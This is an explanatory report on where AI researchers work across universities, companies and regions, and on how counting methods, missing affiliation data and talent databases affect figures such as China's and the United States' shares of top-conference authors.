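# Where AI researchers work and who speaks for them: universities and companies, North America, Europe and Asia

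## Who counts as an AI researcher and how the counts are made

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means designing, testing and studying computer systems for tasks that people do by thinking, such as using language, recognising images or proving theorems. AI researchers work mainly at universities and companies, with smaller numbers at government laboratories and nonprofit institutes, and most live in North America, Europe or Asia. Governments that want an AI industry at home care where these researchers are. Their employers matter to people who hear that "AI researchers" are alarmed, or not alarmed, about the technology and want to know which ones.

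Unlike doctors, AI researchers have no licence or register, so analysts must count them from indirect evidence. The best evidence is papers, which are public and dated, and which list each author's affiliation, the institution where he or she works or studies. From the affiliation, analysts infer the author's country and sector, meaning the type of employer (university, company, government body or nonprofit). Many figures about the AI research community are actually counts of affiliations.

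### How AI research reaches print

AI papers appear as preprints, at conferences or in journals, and the same paper often appears in more than one of these forms. Authors commonly begin by posting a preprint, a version that no referee has checked, on a public server such as arXiv. They may also submit the paper to a conference, where referees accept or reject it within a few months, or to a journal, which can take far longer. Conferences carry the most prestige in machine learning, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whereas journals do in most sciences. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) uses preprints because formal publication can lag by months or years. It draws on 12,520 papers from arXiv's AI category for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025.

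Journals still publish the most AI papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical review, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 260 million research publications. Its chart shows some 124,000 journal articles, roughly 62,000 conference papers and 62,500 preprints. The accompanying text gives the journal share as 62.8 per cent, but the chart's figures make it about 48 per cent. NeurIPS, a conference often used as a sample in studies of leading researchers, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to the business news site KrASIA. The accepted papers equal about 2 per cent of the 2024 publication total.

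### Four populations

The broadest count includes everyone who publishes on AI. This can include an engineer who runs a standard image classifier on photographs of cracked bridges as well as the people who invented the classifier. The count depends on the software used to identify AI papers. Stanford HAI ran titles and abstracts through a program that recognises 2,369 AI topics. The AI observatory of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, uses the same catalogue but counts a paper only if it has an "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" tag. A computer vision paper with neither tag is left out, and the observatory's *OpenAlex Methodological note* says the totals are likely to be conservative.

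Authors at top conferences are a much smaller group, whose papers referees have selected. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from an American think tank, treats NeurIPS authors as a stand-in for the top 20 per cent or so of AI researchers because the conference accepted only 25.6 per cent of submissions in 2022. This is a loose inference, since an acceptance rate covers only submitted papers and leaves out researchers who never submit to NeurIPS. The conference also accepted nearly four times as many papers in 2025 as the 1,428 it took in 2019, so its authors are a less exclusive group than they were. It also leans towards deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged when it first used the sample.

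Even within one conference, each country's share depends on how selective the sample is. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions made up about 40 per cent of the affiliations on poster papers at ICLR 2026, and American institutions about 30 per cent. Among the 4 per cent of papers that the organisers chose for oral presentation, the shares were reversed.

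Frontier companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. Many of their staff publish few papers or none. An engineer who keeps a training run going for three months may contribute as much as anyone to a new model without writing a paper. Companies built more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025 but account for 11.5 per cent of the 2024 publications whose sector Stanford HAI could identify. None of the main data sources directly counts the staff of frontier companies.

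Commercial talent databases start from people instead of papers. Zeki, a data company, assembles career histories from the open web and from vendors. It covers 21 countries and has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. LinkedIn's definition of "AI talent" is even broader. According to Stanford HAI, it includes any member who lists at least two AI engineering skills, or who holds or has held a job that requires AI skills. Many data scientists at banks and retailers would qualify without having done any research. LinkedIn's figure is therefore useful for labour economics but misleading as a count of AI researchers.

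### Dividing the credit for a paper

Most AI papers have several authors, often from several countries, so anyone counting papers has to decide who gets the credit. Under full counting, each country or sector on the paper receives one whole credit. Under fractional counting, the authors share a single credit. First-author counting gives all the credit to the author listed first, who in computer science is usually the person who did most of the work. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) points out that a fractional count can divide the credit equally among the authors, organisations, addresses or countries on the paper, and that these methods give different results.

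Full counting gives every country involved in a joint paper a full credit, so the countries' totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports this as a frequent criticism, along with the reply that full and fractional counts measure different things. A full count measures how many papers a country took part in, while a fractional count comes closer to measuring how much of the work it did, assuming that all authors did equal amounts. The choice also affects citation scores, because papers with authors in several countries are cited more on average and full counting gives those papers more weight.

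Neither method is wrong, but readers need to know which one was used for a figure, and often they cannot find out. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) found far more than two methods in use and no common standard for describing them.

### One paper under every method

A hypothetical paper has four authors. The first is a student at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The second works for Google in California and has an undergraduate degree from Tsinghua. The third is a professor at a university in Zurich who also works half-time at Google's office there and lists both posts. The fourth is a professor at Stanford.

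| Method | China | United States | Switzerland | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal shares per author | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Fractional, equal shares per country or per sector | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fractional, equal shares per institution, Google as one American company | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Fractional, equal shares per institution, Google Zurich as a separate institution | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
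| First-author counting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The company share in the second row is 3/8. Each author gets a quarter of the credit. The Californian's whole quarter counts toward the company sector. The Zurich professor's quarter is split evenly between the university and Google posts, which adds an eighth to the company share. If the counter used only the professor's university post, the company share would drop to 1/4.

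Depending on the counting method, the company's share of this paper is zero, a quarter, three eighths, two fifths, a half, or one whole credit. The usual measure of company involvement ignores fractions and counts a paper as industry-affiliated if at least one author lists a company. This paper therefore counts the same as it would if all four authors worked for Google. Maganur and Kejriwal separate mixed papers from industry-only ones, and would classify this one as mixed.

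Counts by country can also mislead, because they depend on the rule for assigning organisations to countries. For its list of the 100 most cited papers, Stanford HAI assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so work at Google Zurich counted as American. Under that rule, the American share in the per-author count rises from 1/2 to 5/8, while Switzerland keeps 1/8 through the university. If the professor had listed only Google, Switzerland would have had no share.

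Talent studies compare the country where researchers work with their country of origin, which they take from the undergraduate degree. Suppose that, of the same four people, the student also has a Tsinghua undergraduate degree, the Zurich professor took a first degree in Switzerland and the Stanford professor took one in India. Two of the team work in the United States, one in China and one in Switzerland, but by origin two are from China, one is from Switzerland, one is from India and none are from the United States.

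A dispute over ICLR 2026 shows how much these conventions can affect the results. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a chart by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy that spread on social media in spring 2026. He gave every institution one full credit for each paper it appeared on. Among the top 50 institutions, mainland China then held about 44 per cent of the total and the United States about 32 per cent. Including Hong Kong's 7.7 per cent raises China's share above half, so the result also depends on how China is defined. When he split each paper's credit among the institutions involved, China had 28.1 per cent and the United States 28.3. The two pairs of figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only the top 50 institutions, which favours countries whose research is concentrated in a few very large universities. The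 figures for Tsinghua University do not have this problem. It appeared on 332 papers and supplied the first author of 174.

### Authors with two employers

Like the Zurich professor, many leading authors now combine a university post with one at a major AI laboratory, according to AI World. Its chart of NeurIPS 2025 counts each distinct affiliation on a paper, so one person can add both a university and a company to the tally. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in language-processing research, annotators looked people up one by one and wrote "DUAL" beside anyone with both a university job and a company job, leaving the decision about how to treat them for later.

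Dual affiliation distorts measures of collaboration more than measures of output. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) classed a paper as collaborative if it listed at least one academic and one company affiliation. Under that rule, a paper written by the Zurich professor alone would count as an industry–academia collaboration. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* warns of the same inflation in countries where dual affiliation is common.

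Fractional counting only partly solves the problem of authors with more than one post, because papers do not show how these authors divide their time. An even split is reasonable for a professor who spends half the week at a company, but it would give the company the same credit for someone who advises it one day a month. Some authors also list only one of their posts.

### Where the data fail

Missing affiliations are the largest known gap in the counts. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3 per cent of AI publications from 2024, and it attributes the jump in that share to changes in the catalogue's records. The OECD's observatory has affiliations for only about 51 per cent of the AI publications it draws from OpenAlex.

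So many papers have no known country that the country percentages depend heavily on whether those papers are counted. In the 2024 figures, China has 17.8 per cent of publications and the United States 7.3 per cent if they are included, and about 29 and 12 per cent if they are not. The American share also fell by 3 points in the year when the unknown category jumped, and some of that fall may only reflect American papers that were no longer labelled by country. The sector shares in the same chapter leave out the unknowns, so the country and sector figures use different totals.

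Affiliations are probably not missing at random across countries, so rescaling the counts may not correct for the gaps. *Beyond openness* (2025) examined articles from Chinese journals in OpenAlex and found that 68 per cent had some affiliation text and 44 per cent had a link to an identified institution. These figures are for journals in general, not AI papers, but they suggest that OpenAlex understates China's numbers. European records also have gaps. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) compared OpenAlex with Scopus, a commercial rival, and found papers for which OpenAlex had no affiliation text. It concludes that comparisons between institutions may hold despite such gaps, but that absolute numbers are less reliable.

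Missing data seems to be less of a problem for the sector counts. Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify 16,462 of their 44,832 preprints for 2025, so they read a sample of 50 of these. They found that 62 per cent were academic, 30 per cent mixed and 8 per cent from companies alone, compared with 65, 26 and 9 per cent of the papers they had classified. With a sample of 50, a figure like 30 per cent could be off by about 13 points either way, but nothing in the sample suggests that company papers are overrepresented among the unclassified ones.

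A recorded affiliation can also be wrong. When a paper gives none, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's most recent publications, which misplaces people who have moved. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an analysis of company research, found a well-known paper on image recognition filed under "Meta (Israel)", although the author had belonged to Facebook's AI research group and had no known tie to the Israeli office. The analysis therefore merged all the branches of each company, which fixed the error but lost the information about countries.

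Sorting institutions into sectors also takes judgement. Yamauchi and Katsurai used a public registry with eight types of institution and treated only "Company" as industry, so hospitals, government bodies and nonprofits all counted as academic. Maganur and Kejriwal had their classifier treat .gov and .mil email addresses as academic. Stanford HAI counts government separately, at 12.4 per cent of publications with a known sector, which alone would make its academic share lower than theirs. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counted affiliations as non-industry when its labellers were unsure, which can only lower the company share.

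Some papers never enter the databases. The AI Index covers publications in English, which leaves out work that Chinese, Japanese or Korean researchers publish only in their own languages. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the standard databases omitted or garbled papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences, so they extracted the affiliations from 20,549 PDF files. Software sorted most of the institutions, and four people sorted the remaining 1,842 by hand in about 35 hours. Conference records like these are more complete than a general catalogue for the meetings they cover, but they cover nothing else.

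The country of a researcher's undergraduate degree is a usable but rough proxy for nationality. A woman who moved from Shanghai to California at the age of ten and studied at Berkeley counts as American, and an Indian who took a first degree in Singapore counts as Singaporean. The proxy is easily confused with nationality itself. MacroPolo writes of "foreign nationals" working abroad, although it measures origin by degree. Still, some questions require a measure of origin. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked whether AI researchers of Chinese origin were staying in the United States, and affiliations alone cannot identify them.

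Zeki's database omits China, so it cannot support a world ranking and could include at most three of the invented paper's four authors. It is also slow to register moves. According to Stanford HAI, when a profile is out of date, Zeki treats the last known country and employer as current, and it smooths all movements over twelve months. People who changed country recently may therefore still be listed in their old one.

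The closest available measure of company work that never becomes a paper is a list of products. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of notable models, which its staff select for performance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI cautions that this list is not a census. Each model counts toward every country where an author of the accompanying paper has an affiliation, so some models are counted more than once, as in full counting. The list also doesn't show how many people worked on each model, so one built by five researchers counts the same as one built by five hundred. Developers are also disclosing less. They released no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training time of several of their largest systems.

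## Where AI researchers work: North America, Europe and Asia

Most leading AI researchers work in the United States or China. In 2019 the United States had more than five times China's share of NeurIPS authors, but by 2025 China had the larger share. The two countries are still level in some counts of papers, and American organisations still build more of the notable models than Chinese ones do. Europe looks strong in broad counts of papers and people but weak in counts of leading work, while the reverse is often true of South Korea and Singapore.

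### NeurIPS authors from 2019 to 2025

The longest record starts with MacroPolo's first Global AI Talent Tracker, which sampled 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that American institutions employed or taught 59 per cent of the sample, Chinese institutions 11 per cent and European ones 10 per cent, leaving a fifth for the rest of the world. The American figure could be off by about four points either way, but the gap between the United States and China was 48 points. In the second edition, for NeurIPS 2022, the American share was 42 per cent and the Chinese share 28 per cent.

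The newest figures come from *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment's China centre published in September 2026. They tracked 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares for 2022 and 2025.

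| Conference | Study | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 59% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 42% | 28% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The two studies have different figures for 2022, with a gap of more than four points for the United States. The American share fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025 in the newer study, but by 8 points if the newer 2025 figure is compared with the older 2022 one. The order of the countries is the same either way. The fall from 59 per cent in 2019 is only approximate because it combines figures from two studies that do not quite match.

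The number of researchers working in the United States can grow even as the country's share falls. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025. Multiplying each country's share of researchers by the number of papers gives a rough estimate of its contribution, which rose from about 840 papers to about 1,810 for the United States and from about 160 to about 2,150 for China.

Ma attributes the change to both push and pull factors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). As a pull factor, he cites the "formidable" industry China has built through companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Much of the growth comes from people who trained in China and stayed.

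In both countries, a few cities dominate. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) maps the affiliations on every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 and identifies Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs of leading research.

### Counts in which the two countries are close

The United States was still ahead at another top conference in 2025. *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics website Paper Copilot, lists 5,920 authors in the United States and 5,521 in China. The site's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists more authors in China (12,046) than in the United States (9,058). These figures appear to count people once for each paper, so someone with ten papers would count ten times, because the eight countries listed for NeurIPS add up to about five authors per accepted paper. The last column of the table divides the NeurIPS figures by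 each country's 2024 population.

| Country | ICML 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2025, per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5,521 | 12,046 | 9 |
| United States | 5,920 | 9,058 | 27 |
| South Korea | 510 | 1,120 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 777 | 1,044 | 15 |
| Germany | 564 | 924 | 11 |
| Singapore | 423 | 777 | 129 |
| Canada | 459 | 743 | 18 |
| Australia | under 311 | 455 | 17 |
| Japan | 311 | under 455 | under 4 |

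Nearly all of the difference between the two conferences is in the number of Chinese authors per paper. Accepted papers have an average of about 1.8 American authors at ICML and 1.7 at NeurIPS, while the Chinese average rises from 1.7 to 2.3. Submissions to NeurIPS came only a few months after those to ICML, too soon for growth to explain the increase. Chinese researchers may prefer NeurIPS. The ICML records may also be less complete, since they list fewer authors per paper overall, in which case the narrow American lead at ICML could be an artefact.

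Paper Copilot's total for China probably includes Hong Kong. It does not list Hong Kong separately, although the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 author places at NeurIPS, almost as many as all of Australia. In the ICLR 2026 chart that the South China Morning Post described, Hong Kong's share was about a sixth of the mainland's. If the same proportion held at NeurIPS 2025, the mainland would have roughly 10,250 author places, still more than the United States. At ICML, it would have about 4,700, far fewer than the United States.

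Even at a single conference, the choice between first-author counting and full counting can reverse a close result. Suppose Chinese teams lead 45 of 100 papers and American teams lead 40. Ten of the Chinese-led papers have an American co-author, and four of the American-led papers have a Chinese one. China is ahead by first author, 45 to 40, but under full counting the United States has 50 papers (40 plus 10) and China has 49 (45 plus 4).

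The ICLR chart uses full counting by institution, so a paper by Tsinghua, Peking University and Alibaba earns China three credits, while a paper written entirely at Stanford earns the United States one. If Chinese papers tend to list more institutions, this would help explain why China's clear lead in that chart became a tie once each paper's credit was split.

Counts also differ in whether they take affiliations from the papers themselves or from authors' profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles refereeing for these conferences. Praas and colleagues used the profiles for their NeurIPS 2025 data. *ICLR 2026 Affiliation Dataset*, by the developer stared, explains that a profile can attach an author's current job to every paper he or she ever wrote. That dataset uses the affiliations printed on 5,356 papers instead, and AI World made the same change for its own ICLR 2026 count. The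 error should be small in a count made during the conference, as the NeurIPS one was, because few authors change jobs between submitting a paper and presenting it. It is larger in studies that go back to older papers.

Counts from NeurIPS 2026 will need more care. In March 2026 the organisers published a rule that would have barred papers from any organisation under American sanctions. Baptista reported for Reuters that they withdrew it the same week, after China's largest federation for technology professionals began a boycott, and that they apologised and said they had issued it in error. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the damage continued after the rule was withdrawn. Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding for the conference, and some Chinese scientists had refused invitations to help oversee the refereeing. If China's share of NeurIPS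 falls in 2026, the boycott will be a more likely cause than researchers moving.

### All papers, the most-cited papers and new models

Conference authors are a small part of the field. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports four other measures, some of them broader, and the order of the regions varies among them.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
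| Citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 100 most-cited papers of 2021 | 64 | 33 | no combined figure |
| 100 most-cited papers of 2024 | 46 | 41 | no combined figure |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |

Among papers with a known country, China has about 29 per cent, Europe 18 per cent, India 12.4 per cent and the United States, which has the world's largest AI companies, 12.0 per cent. The number of papers depends mostly on how many universities and institutes a country has and how strongly they reward publishing, so it is a poor measure of who is inventing new methods.

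Counting citations instead of publications gives more weight to papers that other researchers use. The American share of citations is about 1.7 times the American share of publications. The ratio is similar for Europe but only about 1.2 for China. Chinese papers are therefore cited less on average, but China publishes so many that it still leads in total citations. The European figures may be somewhat inflated. Stanford HAI credits a paper once to each country involved, so if its European total is the sum of the country totals, a paper by researchers in Germany, France and Italy is counted three times.

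The American lead among each year's 100 most-cited papers has nearly disappeared. The United States contributed to 64 of the papers from 2021, 58 from 2022, 50 from 2023 and 46 from 2024. China contributed to 33 or 34 in each of the first three years and 41 in 2024. The chart lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. A paper with authors in both places counts for both, so China and Hong Kong together had between 41 and 56. If Hong Kong is included with China, the American lead may already be over. The 2024 figures are provisional because papers from that year are still collecting citations.

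The United States is furthest ahead in notable models, with 50 in 2025 to China's 30. South Korea had five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Training such a model takes a great deal of money and computing power, so the count mainly measures where a few rich companies are. OpenAI and Google together released 31 of the models, one more than all of China. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, and may more easily recognise the importance of a model widely used in English. Even a generous correction for that would leave Europe, with two models, far behind the United States.

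### Europe and Canada

These statistics define Europe in different ways. Its share of AI publications is 11.1 per cent in one Stanford HAI chart and 13.5 per cent in another, which uses the World Bank's region of Europe and Central Asia and so includes Russia and Turkey. Figures for the European Union leave out Britain and Switzerland, which were the top European contributors at ICLR 2026, according to AI World. In its list of the 100 largest contributors, Singapore and South Korea were the countries outside the United States and China that were competitive with all 27 EU countries combined. Europe would do much better in that comparison if it included London, Oxford, Cambridge and Zurich.

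The ten European countries in the talent database Zeki have about 165,000 AI authors and inventors, three quarters of the American total of 220,520. Germany has 48,520, the United Kingdom 34,370 and France 18,820. At NeurIPS 2025, though, Britain and Germany together had less than a quarter as many author places as the United States. Many of the people in Zeki's database presumably apply AI in industry or in other sciences and never submit to the top conferences.

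The differences within Europe are as large as those between continents. Switzerland has 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people and Sweden 81, compared with 27 in France and 22 in Italy. France nevertheless produced the European Union's only notable model of 2025, while Germany, which has the most researchers in Zeki's European figures, produced none. The United Kingdom's single model looks odd, given that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work as Google's in its ranking of organisations, and the country count may similarly credit some DeepMind models to the United States.

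Europe's position at the top conferences seems to have weakened recently. MacroPolo found in 2022 that Britain and continental Europe had both slightly improved as places for leading researchers to work. The Carnegie Endowment writes that in 2025 "Europe falters" while Asia outside China rises. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, adds that Peking and Tsinghua universities now head Carnegie's ranking of institutions, and that ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top ranks. Such rankings exaggerate European weakness, because Europe's researchers work at many medium-sized universities. The South China Morning Post's report that Europe supplied less than 10 per cent of papers at ICLR 2026 has the same problem, because it relied on a chart of the top 50 institutions.

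Canada has far fewer AI researchers than the United States, but many for its size. The two countries together produce 8.2 per cent of AI publications, and the United States alone produces 7.3 per cent. Canada filled 743 author places at NeurIPS 2025 and 459 at ICML. Zeki counts 31,450 AI authors and inventors there, nearly as many as in Britain, which has a much larger population. Canada produced only one notable model in 2025, which is a poor indication of how many researchers it has.

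### Asia outside China

East Asia and the Pacific produced 26.4 per cent of all AI publications in 2024, and South Asia produced 8.3 per cent. Together they account for more than half of the papers whose region is known. Most of these papers come from China and India, which are very different places to do AI research. China has leading conference work and frontier companies as well as a very large output of papers, while India has only the large output.

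India has more AI publications than the United States. It also has 50,460 authors and inventors, the second-largest number in Zeki's figures, which leave out China. But it was not among the eight leading countries at either ICML or NeurIPS in 2025, and it had fewer author places at NeurIPS than Australia. It contributed to four of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 and does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of countries with notable models. One reason is that many of its best researchers work abroad.

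South Korea has moved in the other direction, from fifth at ICML 2025 to third at NeurIPS a few months later, where it passed both Britain and Germany. The Carnegie Endowment's study ranks it fourth in the world as a workplace for leading researchers. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), in the Korean business newspaper 헤럴드경제, reports that KAIST, the country's leading science university, rose from 15th to third in the same study's ranking of institutions. However, KAIST is not among the eight most frequent affiliations at NeurIPS 2025 in Paper Copilot's data, so the two rankings probably measure different things. Korea's strength in models depends heavily on one company laboratory, LG AI Research, which built four of the country's five notable models.

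Zeki's count for South Korea is almost certainly too low. Zeki finds 5,960 AI authors and inventors there, fewer than half as many as in the Netherlands. Stanford HAI's patent data show 14.3 AI patents granted per 100,000 South Koreans in 2024, the highest rate in the world, or about 7,400 patents in total. It would be strange for a country to have more new AI patents in a year than AI researchers and inventors. A likely explanation is that Korean career histories are harder to find in the sources Zeki uses to build its profiles. Its count of 6,280 for Japan may be too low for the same reason.

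Even so, Japan's results at the top conferences are modest. It had 311 author places at ICML 2025, fewer than Singapore's 423, although its population is about twenty times as large. Nanyang Technological University and the National University of Singapore stand out in Singapore's contribution. Praas and colleagues single out both, along with KAIST and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in Abu Dhabi only in 2019. Few people who write about "Asian" AI research have the Gulf in mind, although Abu Dhabi is in Asia.

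### Researchers per head

Small, rich countries have the most AI researchers relative to population. Switzerland and Singapore each have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in Zeki's data. Sweden has 81, Finland and the Netherlands 78, Canada 76, the United States 65, Germany 58 and Britain 50. India, despite its large total, has between three and four. South Korea has about 12 and Japan about 5, though the doubts already raised about Zeki's coverage of East Asia apply to both figures.

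Some of the same countries rank differently by author places at NeurIPS. Singapore is still far ahead, with 129 per million people, followed by the United States with 27. South Korea, near the bottom by Zeki's count, has 22, ahead of Canada, Australia, Britain and Germany. China has the largest total but only 9 per million people. Singapore is a city, with its universities and company laboratories inside one boundary, so it would be fairer to compare it with Beijing or the San Francisco Bay Area than with China or the United States, whose averages include large regions with hardly any AI research.

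Estimates of how many researchers each country has differ so much that per-head figures from separate sources aren't comparable. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites the same company for the claim that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Zeki's American figure is almost sixteen times as high as Digital Science's. The two companies are evidently counting different groups of people, and Digital Science's group is much narrower. By Digital Science's numbers, China has about 3.6 active AI researchers per 100,000 people and the United States about 4.1. China's total is more than three times as high only because its population is larger.

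## Where AI researchers were trained and how they move between countries

China educates far more leading AI researchers than it employs, and the reverse is true of the United States. For decades, many of the best graduates of Chinese and Indian universities earned doctorates in the United States and then worked there. Most of the leading Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 are still there, but a growing majority of China's graduates now stay in China both to earn their doctorates and to work.

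### First degrees

In MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, 29 per cent had a first degree from China, 20 per cent from the United States and 17 per cent from Europe. Two later studies applied the same method to NeurIPS 2025. The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers in March 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment traced more than 10,000 authors that September. Where the studies disagree, the table gives a range.

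| Conference | Authors with a Chinese first degree | Authors with an American first degree | Chinese-educated authors working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 29% | 20% | about 33–37% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 46–47% | no figure | 57–58% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 50–57% | 12–13% | 68–69% |

The two studies disagree widely only on the Chinese share in 2025, which is half in The Economist's sample and 57 per cent in Carnegie's. Samples of this size would rarely differ by seven points by chance, so the studies probably treated some authors differently, for instance those whose first degree they could not trace.

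The older figures are less precise. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 points for its 2022 sample of 867 authors. That is wide for a sample of this size because MacroPolo drew 186 whole papers, and co-authors often come from the same country. The changes since 2019 are much larger than 7 points. MacroPolo's staff looked up degrees and jobs on LinkedIn and personal websites. They counted Hong Kong as part of China, so a Tsinghua graduate who becomes a professor in Hong Kong counts as having stayed.

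Nine of the ten universities where the most NeurIPS 2025 authors earned their first degrees are Chinese, according to The Economist. Tsinghua awarded first degrees to 4 per cent of authors, and MIT, the leading American university, to 1 per cent.

American institutions now have about as many AI researchers with first degrees from China as from the United States. In 2019, 31 per cent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from the United States, 27 per cent from China, and 11 per cent each from Europe and India. KrASIA puts the Chinese share at 38 per cent in 2022. The Economist puts it at 35 per cent in 2025, equal to the American share, while the Carnegie Endowment reports that the Chinese share rose by 4 points between 2022 and 2025. The Chinese share has clearly risen since 2019, but these sources conflict on whether it rose or fell after 2022.

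NeurIPS authorship figures may overstate China's part in the field. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that many leading Americans work at secretive companies. It also examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the share among NeurIPS authors in the United States. However, the 483 include marketing and design staff, so the gap among researchers alone is probably smaller.

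### Doctorates and first jobs

Most foreign researchers reach American employers through American universities. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2026) write in *Brain Freeze* that international education is the main way the United States recruits and keeps highly skilled people in science and technology.

Graduates who take this route usually stay. In a study described in Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University examined the careers of thousands of recent AI graduates and found that 80 per cent of the international students stayed after graduating. The think tank ITIF (2026) gives a figure of 89.9 per cent for people on temporary visas who earned doctorates in computer and information science in 2024. That figure is based on definite commitments graduates had made at the time, so some of them may have left since.

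Chinese students increasingly skip graduate study in the United States. About three fifths of the Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2025 did their graduate studies in China, according to The Economist. Of those with a graduate degree from abroad, 28 per cent had returned to China, up from 12 per cent in 2019.

These figures suggest that only roughly a sixth of the Chinese-educated researchers working in China returned from graduate study abroad, while the rest did their graduate studies in China. Out of 100 authors with Chinese first degrees, about 60 stayed for graduate study and 40 went abroad. If 28 per cent of those 40 returned, they would add 11 to the 60 who stayed. The total of 71 is close to the 68 who actually work in China. The difference could be people who took a doctorate in China and then left.

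### Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States

Among the authors in the 2019 sample with Chinese first degrees, 56 per cent were studying or working at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reports that in an earlier analysis, roughly three quarters of the Chinese authors worked outside China, 85 per cent of them in the United States.

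Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in their sample who were at American institutions in 2019. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, but even 80 percent would be a high share after six years of visa disputes, espionage prosecutions and a pandemic.

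The ten who moved to China were influential. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the start-ups is Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same 100 people over time, while The Economist took a new sample of authors, most of whom probably had no paper at NeurIPS 2019. This difference may explain why Sheehan and Zhuang's result seems to conflict with The Economist's finding that nearly 70 per cent of Chinese-educated authors now work in China.

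An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 150 Chinese-educated researchers are active in 2019, 100 in the United States and 50 in China. Over six years, ten of the 100 move to China and three go elsewhere, leaving 87 in the United States and 60 in China. Meanwhile, 450 younger researchers enter the field, of whom 350 stay in China and 100 go to the United States. China's share rises from 33 per cent to 68 per cent (410 of 600). It would still have reached 67 per cent if none of the ten had returned, so almost all the change comes from where the younger researchers chose to work.

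Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions made up about 16 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and, on The Economist's figures, about 11 per cent in 2025. Their contribution still rose from the equivalent of roughly 230 papers to roughly 590, because the conference has grown so much. The United States has more Chinese-educated AI researchers than in 2019, but China's total has grown much faster.

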